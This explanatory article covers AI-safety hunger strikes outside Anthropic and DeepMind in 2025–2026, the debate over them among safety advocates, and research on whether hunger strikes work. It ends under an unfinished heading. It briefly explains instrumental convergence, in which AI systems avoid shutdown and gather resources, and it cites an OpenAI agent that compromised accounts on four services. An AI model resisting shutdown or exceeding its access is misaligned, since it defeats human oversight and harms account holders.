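# Hunger strikes and direct protest as a career choice for AI safety advocates

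## The hunger strikes outside AI companies in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 three men refused food outside the offices of two artificial intelligence companies. Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, sat outside Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet soon joined him. They wanted the companies to stop racing one another to build more powerful AI, because they believed the race could end in human extinction. More fasts followed, the latest by 22-year-old Elliot Callender, who began his outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 and reached the tenth day on 2 December.

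Most people in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, work through research, lobbying or jobs at AI companies. The strikers turned to direct protest, which means acting against a target in person through a march, picket, blockade or fast.

### Why the strikers fear AI

The companies compete to build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level yet built. Their longer-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. That work includes AI research, and a system that can do AI research can help produce a more capable successor, which can then do the research better, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement. The fear is that if it happens quickly, people may end up with systems whose plans they can't understand or correct.

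Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't reach its goal if it is switched off. AI systems with very different goals might therefore all benefit from gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. People who take this idea seriously conclude that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals could push humanity aside, or kill it off, as a by-product of pursuing those goals.

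Trazzi described his concerns in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay that Business Insider based on a conversation with him on the fourth day of his fast. He feared a system that could build its own successors without human oversight, and he thought AI would more likely than not reach that stage before 2030. He did not think the models of 2025 could directly cause a catastrophe. Reichstadter emphasized control, telling Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike* that none of the companies had a practical plan for controlling systems that exceed human abilities.

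The chief executives of Anthropic and DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, both signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The strikers often quoted it. Both men already accepted that the danger was real, so the strikers only had to persuade them that it obliged them to stop.

### How a hunger strike works

A hunger strike is a public refusal of food to press a demand or draw attention to a cause. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a thread on a forum for the effective altruism movement, distinguished two purposes. The first is to gain attention, since onlookers may take a belief more seriously when someone endures so much for it. The second is to coerce the target into giving way to end the fast. Coercion can work only if the target minds the striker's suffering, or being blamed for it, and is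 able to grant the demand.

A striker who promises to stop before serious harm loses much of the power to coerce but still draws most of the attention. Whatever the striker's purpose, a fast of several weeks can cause lasting damage or death.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two organisations are behind much of the street protest against AI. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. An open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, inspired the group's name. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and then grew local chapters around the world. Holly Elmore founded and directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

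Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner took part in PauseAI but fell out with it because they wanted to use civil disobedience and PauseAI rejects lawbreaking. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men launched Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI says it removed both of them in 2025.

The groups differ in their goals as well as their methods. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it believes nobody should ever build it. PauseAI wants development to wait until it can proceed safely. In November 2026 its Bay Area coordinator, Gregory John Ward, told Middlebrook (2026), in *Protest calls for AI treaty*, that the organisation sought an international treaty to pause advanced AI without withdrawing the models already in use. Ward himself would withdraw some of them, so the groups' members are less clearly divided than their official positions.

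The two groups had split over lawbreaking. Refusing food on a public pavement is legal, so people on either side of that dispute could support the hunger strikes.

### Three strikes in September 2025

Reichstadter ate his last meal on the evening of 31 August 2025 and set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street the next day, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. Most of the apparent differences between this and other reports' dates come from how the days are counted. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) put the end of his first week on Sunday 7 September, which fits if 1 September counts as day one. Reports still differ by one day on when he delivered his letter to Amodei. Both outlets say he did so on the first day of the strike, while Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike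 in San Francisco*, gives the date as 2 September.

The letter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. Reichstadter told Zhou that if Amodei refused, he should meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt entitled to put society in danger. The San Francisco Standard lists these points as three demands and adds that Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to use its resources to bring about a halt through international negotiation. An explanation was a far smaller request than a halt, and Reichstadter was ready to settle for it. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins on the ninth day.

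Anthropic was a surprising target, since Amodei has warned about the risks of AI more openly than most of his rivals, but Trazzi thought this made it a good one. He argued online that many of Anthropic's employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate there than at a company whose staff did not. He also argued that Amodei would look inconsistent with his warnings if he was responsible for any action against the strike. Reichstadter seems to have had the staff in mind too. During a video call with Sheremet, he told the Bible story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if it holds ten righteous people, and then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

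Reichstadter set no end date and said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Business Insider, and about two weeks into the fast The San Francisco Standard reported that the company had still not responded publicly. Davis reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026) that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, so the fast would have ended around the start of October. Davis mentions no meeting with Amodei.

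Trazzi began his strike in London a few days after Reichstadter's. Reichstadter said they had not planned it together, though Trazzi announced his strike as an act of support. Trazzi's demand was narrower. In a statement reposted on 6 September in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so, which is known as a conditional pause. The San Francisco Standard blurred this difference when it wrote that Trazzi was asking for a halt on that condition "like Reichstadter", whose own statement contains no such condition.

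Trazzi also worded the demand in two ways. His posted statement was about the *development* of frontier models, but in his comments to Business Insider and in an essay he gave the outlet, he spoke of not *releasing* any more of them. The difference matters because a company that promised only not to release models could keep training stronger ones in private and use them to speed up its own research, which Trazzi said he feared most. The posted statement is therefore the better guide to what he wanted.

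His fast lasted about a week. Business Insider reported around 8 September that he was three days into it, which suggests he started on the 5th or 6th. He announced the end on a Thursday, which was 11 September judging by the surrounding dates. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop. Earlier that week he had told a critic online that he considered the strikes relatively safe because they had been short so far.

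DeepMind, like Anthropic, did not immediately respond to Business Insider. Trazzi later wrote that DeepMind employees had backed the protest internally. He made the claim in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post releasing a 22-minute documentary about the protest. The post gives no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell whether he meant a few friendly conversations or something larger.

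Sheremet's demand matched Trazzi's almost word for word. Unlike Trazzi, he announced a limit at the start, saying he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. He says he joined a strike already under way, but The San Francisco Standard reports that the two men started together, about six days before Trazzi stopped. Sheremet continued alone after Trazzi collapsed. Davis notes that the London strike ended before Reichstadter's. When Trazzi went home, Google had not made the statement he and Sheremet were asking for.

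At least one other striker in this first wave did not sit outside a company. He livestreamed his fast and answered questions about it on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty pausing AI research. He planned to fast for at least 18 days, whereas Sheremet had set a maximum, and said he would not fast to death. He also said he would have considered going to an AI company's office if someone had solved his visa and money problems. When asked whether he was doing it for attention, he said yes. His strike is the clearest example of one with almost no coercive element, since neither government had any reason to know about it.

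### City Hall, and Callender's eight conditions

Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. Two months later the tactic returned to Anthropic's door.

In June 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) discusses that report alongside its coverage of the strike. Then, in a November filing for its stock market listing, the company disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement, which Trazzi had described as a future danger.

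Callender posted his first daily update on 23 November, and his slogan was that Anthropic should "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender round a table of empty plates. He spoke of going 40 days or more. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that this would be bad press for Anthropic. No striker has stated the coercive purpose more plainly. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. On 2 December, when Pho published *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), Callender was on his tenth day of fasting.

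He also published eight conditions and said any one of them would end the strike. The table sorts them by who or what could bring them about.

| Who or what could meet it | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | It puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone" |
| Anthropic alone | It halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty |
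| Governments | They ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training |
| Governments | California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country |
| Callender's health | It declines past thresholds he has set for himself |
| Callender's judgement | He decides that his time is better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition |
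| Outside events | Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions |
| Outside events | Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours |

According to TechSpot, Callender would have accepted a warning label alone, although Davis lists the warning with the halt and the lobbying money as his demands, which could suggest that he wanted all three. Callender wanted the label to explain instrumental convergence, tell users how long researchers had been discussing the risk of extinction, and point them to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

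Oddly, the slogan itself is not on the list, so Anthropic could not have ended the strike by giving up recursive self-improvement alone. It would have had to either stop all AI development and hand over most of its money, or print the warning.

The treaty in Callender's first condition for governments could not be negotiated and ratified during a hunger strike, so that condition was closer to a statement of what he ultimately wanted. The second, an executive order, can be issued quickly. He also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and push for a special session of the state legislature on recursive self-improvement, though this was not one of his conditions.

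The last four conditions let him stop for reasons unrelated to winning. The one about agents is the hardest to interpret, but he presumably thinks a sound theory of how AI systems choose their actions would make them easier to control. The health threshold and the condition about better uses of his time make him less likely to die, but they also show Anthropic that the strike will probably end even if the company does nothing. Reichstadter announced no such conditions in 2025, and in that respect he put more pressure on his target and took a greater risk himself.

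### What the demands would have cost

Reichstadter's main demand would have ended Anthropic's business as it then stood. Wilkins notes that the company had just raised some $13 billion from investors to develop AI further. A company that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones for a while, but customers would drift to rivals with better ones, and those rivals would continue developing AI. Reichstadter's call for Anthropic to work towards an international halt addressed that problem, but it did nothing to reduce what the company would lose by stopping first.

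Callender's version of the halt would have cost Anthropic even more. He asked the company to hand over 80% of its revenue, which would in effect have made it a lobbying organisation with a shrinking income. It would have had to pay its staff and run its models for existing customers with the remaining 20%, and it seems unlikely that it could have done so for long.

Trazzi's conditional pause would have required little of DeepMind at first. Hassabis only had to make a statement, which would not have committed the company to anything until every other major developer agreed. The likelihood of that depends on who counts as major, which Trazzi did not specify in his statement. His essay mentions OpenAI and Anthropic. If Chinese developers also count, the promise becomes easier to make but much less likely ever to take effect. Making it would still have carried some risk. Competition authorities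 scrutinize rivals who agree to hold back products, and Hassabis would have had to explain to his staff and shareholders why stopping might be right. He publicly addressed the question of a pause in January 2026.

Engineers could have added Callender's warning to Anthropic's products with little trouble, and its central claim was already public. TechSpot points out that Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus that AI might bring about the outcome in Callender's heading. But investors expect a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, and few customers read one. Showing the same warning to every user, when competitors' products carried nothing similar, would have hurt Anthropic's business, though far less than a halt. Adding the warning would also have let Anthropic continue the research that Callender was protesting against.

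Reichstadter fell back on the smallest request of all, about an hour of Amodei's time. Anthropic gave no public sign of granting it in the first two weeks. The company may have expected him to give up. It may also have worried that meeting one hunger striker would encourage others. Callender has since given some grounds for that worry, since he intends to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic puts up his warning.

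## The argument among safety advocates over hunger strikes

Some of the strikers' firmest critics shared their fear of AI. In September 2025, during the fasts, the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin wrote on LessWrong that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they had never started. Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind, and other forum members joined in. Several of them made predictions, some of which can now be checked.

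### Samin's objections and Trazzi's reply

Samin accepted that hunger strikes can work, but thought they need a just demand, a wise strategy, a body of supporters, and a target that must either give in or look like a villain for refusing. He thought these strikes fell short because no AI company would halt its main business over a handful of outsiders refusing to eat. He also expected that the public would not think worse of a company for refusing, since most people did not yet believe that stopping AI justified a hunger strike.

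He also doubted that the strikers had a theory of change, meaning an account of how an action is supposed to achieve its goal. He had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and thought Reichstadter was doing it mainly because it felt like the right thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting".

Trazzi replied that the criticism fitted Reichstadter better than him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi was asking only for a conditional pause, which he thought Hassabis could comfortably promise given his public statements on safety. Samin had also said that American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely. Trazzi pointed to two Business Insider articles and three interviews he had given in the previous 24 hours. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of this coverage went viral in the United States with a good message.

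Trazzi also said that staff from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had encouraged him in the street. Another forum member noted that Trazzi had reported on Twitter talking with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the company's best-known researchers, who was "vaguely sympathetic". This was more than the forum member had expected, and it improved their opinion of the strike. Samin was unmoved, because some people at DeepMind already rated the risk of extinction extremely high and he doubted that a hunger striker would change what they did at work.

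Trazzi and Samin also disagreed about blame. Trazzi said he had never framed Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that a hunger strike is a poor tool for anyone who doesn't want to cast its target as one. A forum member explained that most protests object to a decision, but a hunger strike makes the target look like someone who would let a person suffer. Others saw nothing wrong with that, because they thought the heads of AI companies were failing to check whether they were building something lethal. Samin's argument is stronger in Trazzi's case, because Trazzi's demand was friendly and a fast is an odd way to make a friendly request.

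Trazzi offered to reopen the discussion at the end of the year. Samin accepted and suggested posting predictions beforehand. Trazzi had written that the London strike was "net good" but had not said how to measure that.

### The empty threat

One forum member met Trazzi before the strike and told him that if he wasn't willing to die, DeepMind could ignore him because the strike would end by itself. If he was willing and did die, the world would lose someone who could have done useful work, and DeepMind should still have ignored him. The forum member didn't explain why DeepMind should have ignored him in that case, but an obvious reason is that giving in would encourage more hunger strikes, including some for worse causes.

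This dilemma is hard to answer if the purpose is coercion. Nobody could read Sheremet's announced limit as a threat to starve to death. But the dilemma overlooks the risk of an accident. A striker who doesn't want to die can still misjudge his body, as Trazzi did before he fainted, and the company can't know when he will stop. A company that fears an accident has some reason to act, but this pressure grows as the striker loses control of the danger, so a striker can hardly plan on it.

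Most defenders gave up on coercion and argued that a fast can work without it. When someone on LessWrong asked how the livestreamed fast could change anything, another reader replied that it would not change company policy by itself but was a "costly signal" of belief. A costly signal is an action so hard or unpleasant that people are unlikely to take it unless they mean it. Anyone can write that AI may kill everyone, but few people would go hungry for weeks unless they believed it.

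A hunger strike shows sincerity, but Samin thought the public instead needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why they think so. A fast conveys neither. He is right that it proves nothing about AI, but sincerity matters where people doubt it. Some suspect that talk of extinction is a kind of advertising for the AI companies, and a man going hungry outside one of them is hard to explain that way.

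A bigger difficulty is that a hunger strike is more convincing the more it harms the striker. Three days without food show little conviction, and a fast long enough to show a great deal, such as thirty days, may do permanent damage. A striker who wants people to believe him therefore has much the same incentive to go too far as one who wants the company to give in to his demands.

Trazzi had given the forum member who posed the dilemma a different reason for fasting, which was that others might follow his example. Sheremet then joined him. Another participant in the discussion called this a weak defence, arguing that if the recruits are unwilling to die, their threat is as empty as Trazzi's, and if they are willing, he has drawn them into a greater risk than he took himself. The objection about empty threats no longer applies if nobody was making a threat, since several people fasting attract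 more notice than one, but the objection about risk still holds because Trazzi could not choose who followed him or how far they went.

### Whether any attention is good attention

One of the more favourable commenters thought the main goal was to draw attention to AI risk, as long as the attention wasn't wholly hostile. He suggested asking whether an action gets attention, whether that attention is mostly positive, and whether the action involves lying or breaking the law. Another wrote that the public had to start taking the idea of extinction from AI seriously, and that fasting might be especially useful while so few people were doing it.

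Samin thought attention was a very bad thing to aim for, because luddites and crackpots get it too. He wrote that AI safety advocates differ from cranks in that their arguments check out and their predictions hold, and he wanted tactics that made use of this. The forum member who posed the dilemma conceded that the strike had more or less worked as publicity, but he feared it would make the public image of AI protest more like Stop AI's.

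The strikes did get press coverage. *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi's funding request for a documentary about his protest, lists The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde. This coverage counts against a prediction on the effective altruism forum that such a strike would almost certainly reach only people who already agreed. It doesn't settle Samin's point, since a newspaper story can make readers worry about AI or make them wary of people who worry about it.

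### A promise that is cheap to make

Samin thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that every other major company would agree to halt unless the US government made them. Hassabis's promise would then never take effect, and its only value would be to show where DeepMind stood. Samin suggested asking him instead to call on the government to make every company halt, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

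A reader who was sceptical of hunger strikes in general replied that the demand was clever for exactly this reason. DeepMind could grant it while giving up almost nothing, because the others would refuse, and campaigners for a pause would win a lot of publicity. Samin answered that it still would not help in practice. Both can be right, because campaigners could quote the promise to the next company even if it never took effect and so restrained nobody.

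Another participant added that the strikers needed only one chief executive to reply, because those who stayed silent would then look bad. Samin doubted that a reply from Hassabis would make Amodei look especially villainous, but he conceded that a journalist might then put the question to Amodei, who could no longer avoid it.

Employees of the AI companies later chose something closer to Samin's alternative. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not yet ask it to stop anyone.

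### Martyrs and imitators

Samin wanted the AI safety community to have a strong norm against risking one's life. He said he would give his own for some small chance of preventing disaster, but he thought most people who believe they face such a choice are mistaken. He therefore argued that the community should presume a would-be martyr has miscalculated, especially when people with the same values disagree about what the sacrifice would achieve.

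One reader objected that "the math is trivial" because he would die to reduce the risk of human extinction by a fairly small percentage. He added that the moral rules against endangering other people mostly don't apply to risking one's own life. But the math is trivial only if his death would reduce the risk, which Samin doubted. Another reader supported the norm because he feared that suicidal people who needed help would use AI risk to justify dying.

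One commenter in the discussion raised the case of Thich Quang Duc, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in 1963 to protest against the persecution of Buddhists. Photographs of his death went round the world, and within months the United States had withdrawn its support from South Vietnam's president, who fell in a coup. The commenter also noted that the sociologist Michael Biggs has identified more than 500 self-immolations in protest over the following four decades, many of which seem to have been pointless or to have served bad causes. Quang Duc's case also gives Samin some support, because he acted after ordinary protest had failed, with his community's blessing and a plan for reaching the press. The AI strikers did not have their community's backing in this way.

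None of the strikers in September 2025 announced a fast to the death, but the man who livestreamed his strike wrote that he might consider one if there were a more than 50% chance of superintelligence within a year. People who expect superintelligence soon could come to believe that this condition has been met, which is a reason for the community to agree on a norm before then.

The sharpest criticism came from the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had separated attention from coercion. He thought Reichstadter's fast looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. He argued that if it impressed people in his own circles, others would copy it to win the same attention. He reported the post about it to the moderators because he didn't want the forum to publicise the behaviour. Another member replied that people in the movement were too quick to call such tactics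 useless. He had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests and thought they probably worked, though he was very uncertain whether this applied to hunger strikes.

The commenter was right about imitation. Trazzi wrote that he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join the London strike, and Parker later sat down beside Callender. But Trazzi had hoped for this and counted each new striker as a success, while the commenter saw another person in danger, so the facts alone can't settle their disagreement. Hiding the strikes would also have made it harder for friends and critics to talk a striker into stopping.

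### What Hassabis said at Davos

Trazzi released his documentary on 8 January 2026. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he called it the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had done the strike. Twelve days later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). She asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said, "I think so."

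Trazzi's protest group treats this as a win. In its announcement of a march for that June, Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote that Hassabis had said he was open to a conditional pause and that this had been the main demand of the London protest. His answer was close to the demand but differed in two ways. Trazzi had asked for a public statement that DeepMind *would halt*, while Chang asked whether Hassabis would *advocate* a pause, which he could do and still lose the argument inside Google. Chang's condition was also stricter because it covered every country, while Trazzi's posted statement mentioned only the other major companies.

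Hassabis was giving a hedged answer to a hypothetical question, not making a commitment. There was no definition of a pause and no way to tell whether the condition had been met. The group seems to know this, since it used its march announcement to ask Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make a public statement on the same question.

Hassabis had been saying similar things for years. In an episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), the host asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. He replied "Potentially," and said that as AGI came near, it might be best to stop improving the systems' performance and study them in detail with help from the world's best mathematicians. In 2023 he refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause, arguing that only the signatories would stop and that a pause needed the whole world, including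 China. Seven months before the strike, he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules for AI had to be international.

Chang's question therefore removed Hassabis's main objection before he answered. Someone who knew his record but had never heard of the hunger strike could have predicted roughly what he would say. His view may have shifted on one point. He had also argued against a long moratorium because chips would keep improving during it, so almost anyone could build dangerous AI once it ended. That objection applies even if the whole world pauses, and he still said yes to Chang. But she didn't specify a ten-year pause, and a three-word answer is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

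In a report to his funders, Trazzi called the remark the documentary's main impact. His evidence is that friends at DeepMind sent him many comments about the film. He assumes from this that staff watched it, and that this either put pressure on Hassabis or led Chang to ask the question. He cites nothing from Hassabis or Chang. The timing fits, but reporters routinely ask AI executives about slowing down, and many do so at Davos.

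He also reports that the film cost about $13,500 in contractors' fees and drew 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is under two minutes per view for a 22-minute film. A small group probably watched to the end, and some of them may have worked at DeepMind. The film could have had an effect through those few people, but the overall viewing figures don't show that it did.

### Whether the other companies followed

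Stop The AI Race also quotes Amodei as saying at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The World Economic Forum's transcript of their joint session does not contain that phrase, but it does contain a similar one. Amodei said he would like more time before AGI, but that companies could not slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology. Arguing for export controls, he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". Hassabis said in the same session that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination.

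January therefore brought no clear sign that one executive's answer would force the others to match it. A better test came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay or its general direction within nine hours. So the heads of these companies do respond to one another, much as the forum member had guessed. But a hunger strike doesn't appear to have prompted them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning.

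The executives also agreed to less than the strikers wanted. Altman said pacing did not mean stopping, and Amodei ranked a full pause as the hardest of his proposals to achieve. By December he was suggesting that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

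### Anthropic's earlier promise to pause

Stop The AI Race also claimed that in February 2026 Anthropic "quietly dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

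On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this arrangement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments.

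The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy the same day and explained at length why it had found the old one unworkable. But the announcement does not contain the word "pause", and a reader who did not know the earlier policy could easily miss what had been removed.

Anthropic also kept some promises to delay that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it says it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its main competitors can make strong safety arguments for their own models, it says it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. The contents list in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix that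 held these promises.

This falls short of a conditional pause. If every rival stopped, Anthropic would presumably be in the lead and could resume alone once it had a good enough safety argument. The company has also explained why it would be wary of promising more. In June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it said that a credible slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had done so. It said that training runs are easy to hide and that any developer who continued in secret could take the lead.

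## What research on protest and hunger strikes shows

Samin and Trazzi disagreed partly about facts. Researchers have measured how often hunger strikes win concessions and how drastic protest affects support for a cause. But they have mostly studied prison hunger strikes, road blockades and rallies of thousands, which are very different from one man's hunger strike outside Anthropic.

### How often hunger strikes succeed

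*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) has the broadest count of hunger strikes, covering those reported from 1906 to 2004 in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. It concludes that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state", and that they appealed to people with little power and few political opportunities. Inquest, a magazine about imprisonment, puts the number of strikes at more than a thousand and calls the tactic "extremely effective" based on this research.

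That encouraging result depends on which strikes reached the newspapers. An editor is more likely to run a story about a government backing down than one about a prisoner who refused food for two days and gave up. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 strikes succeed, and newspapers report 80% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. A researcher who counts the stories would find 16 successes and 24 failures, a success rate of 40% instead of the true 20%.

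Collecting more newspapers doesn't fix this. The odds of success in the reported strikes equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates. In the example, the true odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 80 to 30, or about 2.67, so the reported odds are about 0.67, or two successes for every three failures. If newspapers reported 8% of successes and 3% of failures, the researcher would have a tenth as many cases but the reported odds would still be wrong by the same amount.

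Prison records suggest that newspapers miss many hunger strikes. Villanova University's *Hunger Strikes British Prisons 1913 1940* draws on an official register of 1,239 refusals of food by criminal prisoners, not counting suffragists. That is about as many cases in one country over 27 years as the newspaper study found worldwide in almost a century. The comparison is rough, because a newspaper may treat a mass strike as one event while a register lists each prisoner. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) found 292 strikes in a single US state's prison system between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 71% lasted three days or less, so the New York Times probably reported few of them.

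Newspaper records most likely make hunger strikes look more successful than they are. Strikers' deaths can bias the record in the opposite direction, since they are widely reported and rarely count as successes, but they are probably far less common than failed strikes that get little coverage.

Comparisons between types of target may be less affected by this problem. Hagesæter (2014), in *Achieving justice by starvation*, sorted media-reported strikes by whether they ended in concession, surrender, death or a forced end, and tested which circumstances made each ending more likely. Coalition governments conceded more readily than others. This result holds if newspapers favour successes to the same degree under both kinds of government, which seems plausible. He also found that strikes had a slightly better chance of success in non-democracies, but this result is less reliable because censorship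 there may hide more of the failures.

Hagesæter also found that states learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. The best-known example is from Britain. *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923* treats each strike as a contest in which either side can back down, and one side did in the vast majority of cases. In 1913 the "Cat and Mouse" Act let the government release starving prisoners and arrest them again once they had recovered. The government no longer had to choose between conceding and letting prisoners die. An AI company is in an even easier position because it isn't holding the striker. By the time Callender sat down outside Anthropic, the company had already seen Reichstadter fast for 30 days and go home.

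### Prisons and doorsteps

A state is responsible for keeping its prisoners alive, and it controls most of what they are likely to ask for, much of which is cheap to provide. Shwaikh and Gould (2023), in *Prison Hunger Strikes in Palestine*, credit strikes with winning Palestinian prisoners foam mattresses in 1976 and beds in 1980. Of Reichstadter's demands, perhaps only the meeting was as easy to grant as a bed.

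The number of strikers matters less than one might expect. In 2004, by one participant's account, about 9,000 Palestinian prisoners fasted for 19 days and won nothing, and their conditions then got worse. In 2012, about 2,000 fasted for 28 days. Former strikers told Shwaikh and Gould that this strike got prisoners out of solitary confinement and won their demands, including family visits from Gaza. Shwaikh and Gould attribute much of the difference to unity among the prisoners and protests outside. They openly support the strikers and rely heavily on interviews with them, so their explanation reflects the participants' view. But it fits the finding by Scanlan and colleagues that hunger strikes matter partly because they mobilise third parties.

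The monograph opens with Khader Adnan, a baker whom Israel detained without charge. In 2015, when he had gone 55 days without food, hundreds of people camped outside his hospital, and Israel agreed to free him. In May 2023, a few months after the monograph came out, he died in an Israeli prison nearly three months into another hunger strike.

Shwaikh and Gould also describe an older custom that looks more like the AI strikes. Early Irish law let a wronged person fast on the wrongdoer's doorstep. A wrongdoer who let the person die there had to compensate the family. In British India, peasants fasted at moneylenders' doors to get more time to repay. Like Amodei and Hassabis, these targets were private individuals. But the demand was usually about a particular debt or injury, and a neighbour who ignored the fast lost money or honour. Anthropic faces no such penalty, and Samin doubted that the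 public would impose one.

### The Berlin climate strike

A closer precedent is the hunger strike that young climate activists began in Berlin's government quarter at the end of August 2021. They wanted a public conversation with the three leading candidates for chancellor before the election on 26 September, and a citizens' assembly on climate policy. The candidates did not hold the conversation in time. Most of the strikers dropped out, and the last two said they would also refuse water. The day before the election, one of the candidates, Olaf Scholz, promised to talk to them afterwards, and they ended the strike. He talked to them in November, shortly before he became chancellor.

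The main demand was much closer to Reichstadter's fallback request for a meeting with Amodei than to a demand to halt AI development. One person could easily grant it, yet the strikers got it only after it could no longer affect the vote. Scholz also had a reason to care that Amodei lacks, because he was hours from an election and a striker's death would have been a national story. Trazzi sought more from Hassabis than Scholz gave, since a meeting commits nobody to a policy.

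The Berlin strike also brought together two strikers who later helped found Letzte Generation (Last Generation). The group became known across Germany for blocking roads, a tactic that annoys the public far more than fasting does.

### What drastic protest does to public support

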